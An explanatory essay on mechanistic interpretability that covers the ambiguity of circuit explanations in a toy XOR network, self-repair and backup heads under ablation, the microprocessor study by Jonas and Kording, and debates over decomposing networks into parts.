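A staircase light with two switches computes XOR, the function that is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR using two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched for every smaller circuit inside the network that gives the right answers on its own, and found 85. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates (such as AND and OR) in 536 ways on average, which gave 45,543 explanations in total. They also started from two known algorithms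 for XOR and found 159 ways to match one of them perfectly to the network's neurons.

A larger version of the staircase network shows how this can happen. It keeps h1 and h2 and adds two units:

h3 = max(0, a − b)

h4 = max(0, b − a)

result = 0.5 × (h1 − 2 × h2) + 0.5 × (h3 + h4)

The light is on if the result is above 0.25. With one switch up, both halves contribute 0.5 and the result is 1. Otherwise the result is 0.

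One researcher deletes h3 and h4, finds that the light still works, and concludes that the network checks whether at least one switch is up, but not both. Another deletes h1 and h2, and concludes that it checks whether switch a is up and switch b is down, or the reverse. Each circuit gives the correct output in all four cases, but the full network uses all four units.

The ambiguity arises here because the researchers look only at the light, so they miss that deleting either pair lowers the result from 1 to 0.5. If they compared the results themselves, they would find that all four units are needed. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers should also have to justify what their explanations leave out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would solve the problem, since an explanation with one more neuron may be just as good.

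As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by searching for circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, possibly because the network had less spare capacity. It is therefore unclear how the problem scales to language models, which have far more neurons but also perform far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues add that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network.

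### Self-repair

The larger staircase network also shows why removing parts one at a time can be misleading. Deleting both pairs of units breaks the light, but deleting either pair leaves it working, so each pair seems unimportant when tested alone.

Language models have similar backups. In GPT-2 Small, researchers have documented eight attention heads that back up three others in a task about choosing the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the model's heads by how much damage removing each one does. This ranking separates the backups from the other heads with an AUC of only 0.60, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Removing the three main heads first, then ranking the rest by how much their importance grows, raises the AUC to 0.94.

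*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that this compensation is common but imperfect for attention heads in later layers. If parts take on new roles when others are missing, it is hard to say what any part does by itself.

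Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts do not change roles. Suppose part A adds 5 to a model's score for the right answer, and a later part B adds 1 − 0.6 × A. Together they give 5 + (1 − 3) = 3. Without A, B adds 1, so the score falls by 2 instead of 5. B appears to have compensated for the loss of A, since its contribution rose from −2 to +1, but it followed the same formula throughout.

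Deleting A cannot distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it compares only two cases, A intact and A removed. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually in four language models that judge whether statements are true or false. In these models, one or two neurons carry a little over half of the effect. The researchers weakened or reversed the signal of those neurons and measured how 81 later parts responded.

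For 68 of the 81, the contribution changed reliably in a straight line with signal strength. Of these, 52 worked against the main signal, like B, and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted fairly well the contributions at strengths in between. The size of a part's response could be roughly predicted from the weights alone, using how closely the direction it reads matches the direction the main neuron writes (a rank correlation of 0.73).

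This is encouraging for part-by-part explanations, because a person can learn a fixed formula for a part. But removing a part measures its effect together with the responses of everything after it. The evidence is also limited to true-or-false judgements and one circuit in GPT-2, where seven of the ten heads tested followed the rule. In the four larger models, the straight line holds only for signals within their natural range.

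### A microprocessor with known parts

Methods for explaining a network are hard to judge when nobody knows the right explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles that engineers understand completely. Using a simulation, they could see every connection between the chip's 3,510 transistors, and the state of each transistor while the chip started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

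They first removed one transistor at a time. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors kept all the games from starting, while removing any one of another 1,565 kept none from starting. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors perform simple functions, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need at that point and the others did not, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

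They also looked for transistors whose activity depended on the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. A few depended on it strongly, as a neuron in the visual system might, although none of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting the brightness. A researcher who names a latent after the texts that activate it could likewise mistake a correlation for the latent's function.

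The methods failed to recover how the chip is organised, even though the rules for each transistor were already known. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers (small stores of numbers), and these carry out instructions. Students learn how the chip works from these larger parts, and can mostly ignore single transistors once they know what an adder does. This organisation is close to Simon's idea of a nearly decomposable system.

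The study therefore shows that complete data on a system's smallest parts may not reveal its larger ones, but not that the system can't be understood through its parts. Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one addition, instead of starting a whole game. Gao and colleagues' tasks are closer to this, since each isolates one simple behaviour. However, no designer divided a trained network into adders and registers, so it may not contain such convenient parts.

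### Better parts or a view of the whole?

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside neural networks, depends on those networks containing explanations that people can extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks do contain such explanations. But they also hold that the field can succeed only if a further conjecture, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism, is true.

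Bushnaq and colleagues hope to explain single predictions first, then combine those explanations to cover narrow behaviours, such as closing brackets, and then broader ones, "eventually approaching a complete reverse engineering of the model". They therefore require that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination. If one explanation uses pieces 1 and 2 and another uses pieces 2 and 3, a network with all three should still make both predictions. They are unsure whether their current decomposition is robust enough for this.

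Gao and colleagues are more cautious. They want to build readable models with abilities up to those of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for the same circuits in larger models. But they think capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", in which case no choice of parts would make those computations simple to describe.

Others object to treating features as separate parts. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) uses the example of a network that stores "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" in three dimensions. The three hand signs share a plane, and the two sides of the coin share a line at right angles to it. If the hand signs are 120 degrees apart, "rock" gives a reading of −0.5 for "paper", as with A and B in the earlier example. That reading was noise to be removed in the earlier example, but here it reflects the fact that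 a player who chooses rock has not chosen paper. A list of five separate directions would lose this relationship, so the paper proposes studying how all the features interact at once.

This objection is strongest against methods that only produce a list of features. Researchers can still measure the angles between directions, and the quotation-mark circuit shows how two features work together. But the objection does mean that naming the features is only part of understanding the network.

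Some critics reject the whole programme. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites a May 2025 article by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott entitled "The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability".

A more modest aim is to explain only the behaviour that someone cares about. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to match a large one on a narrow but important range of tasks, such as those involving deception. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* likewise decomposes only the weights that matter for chosen data, which takes much less computation than decomposing the whole model. Choosing the data is difficult, because an explanation based on examples of deception that people already recognise may miss the parts that produce other kinds.
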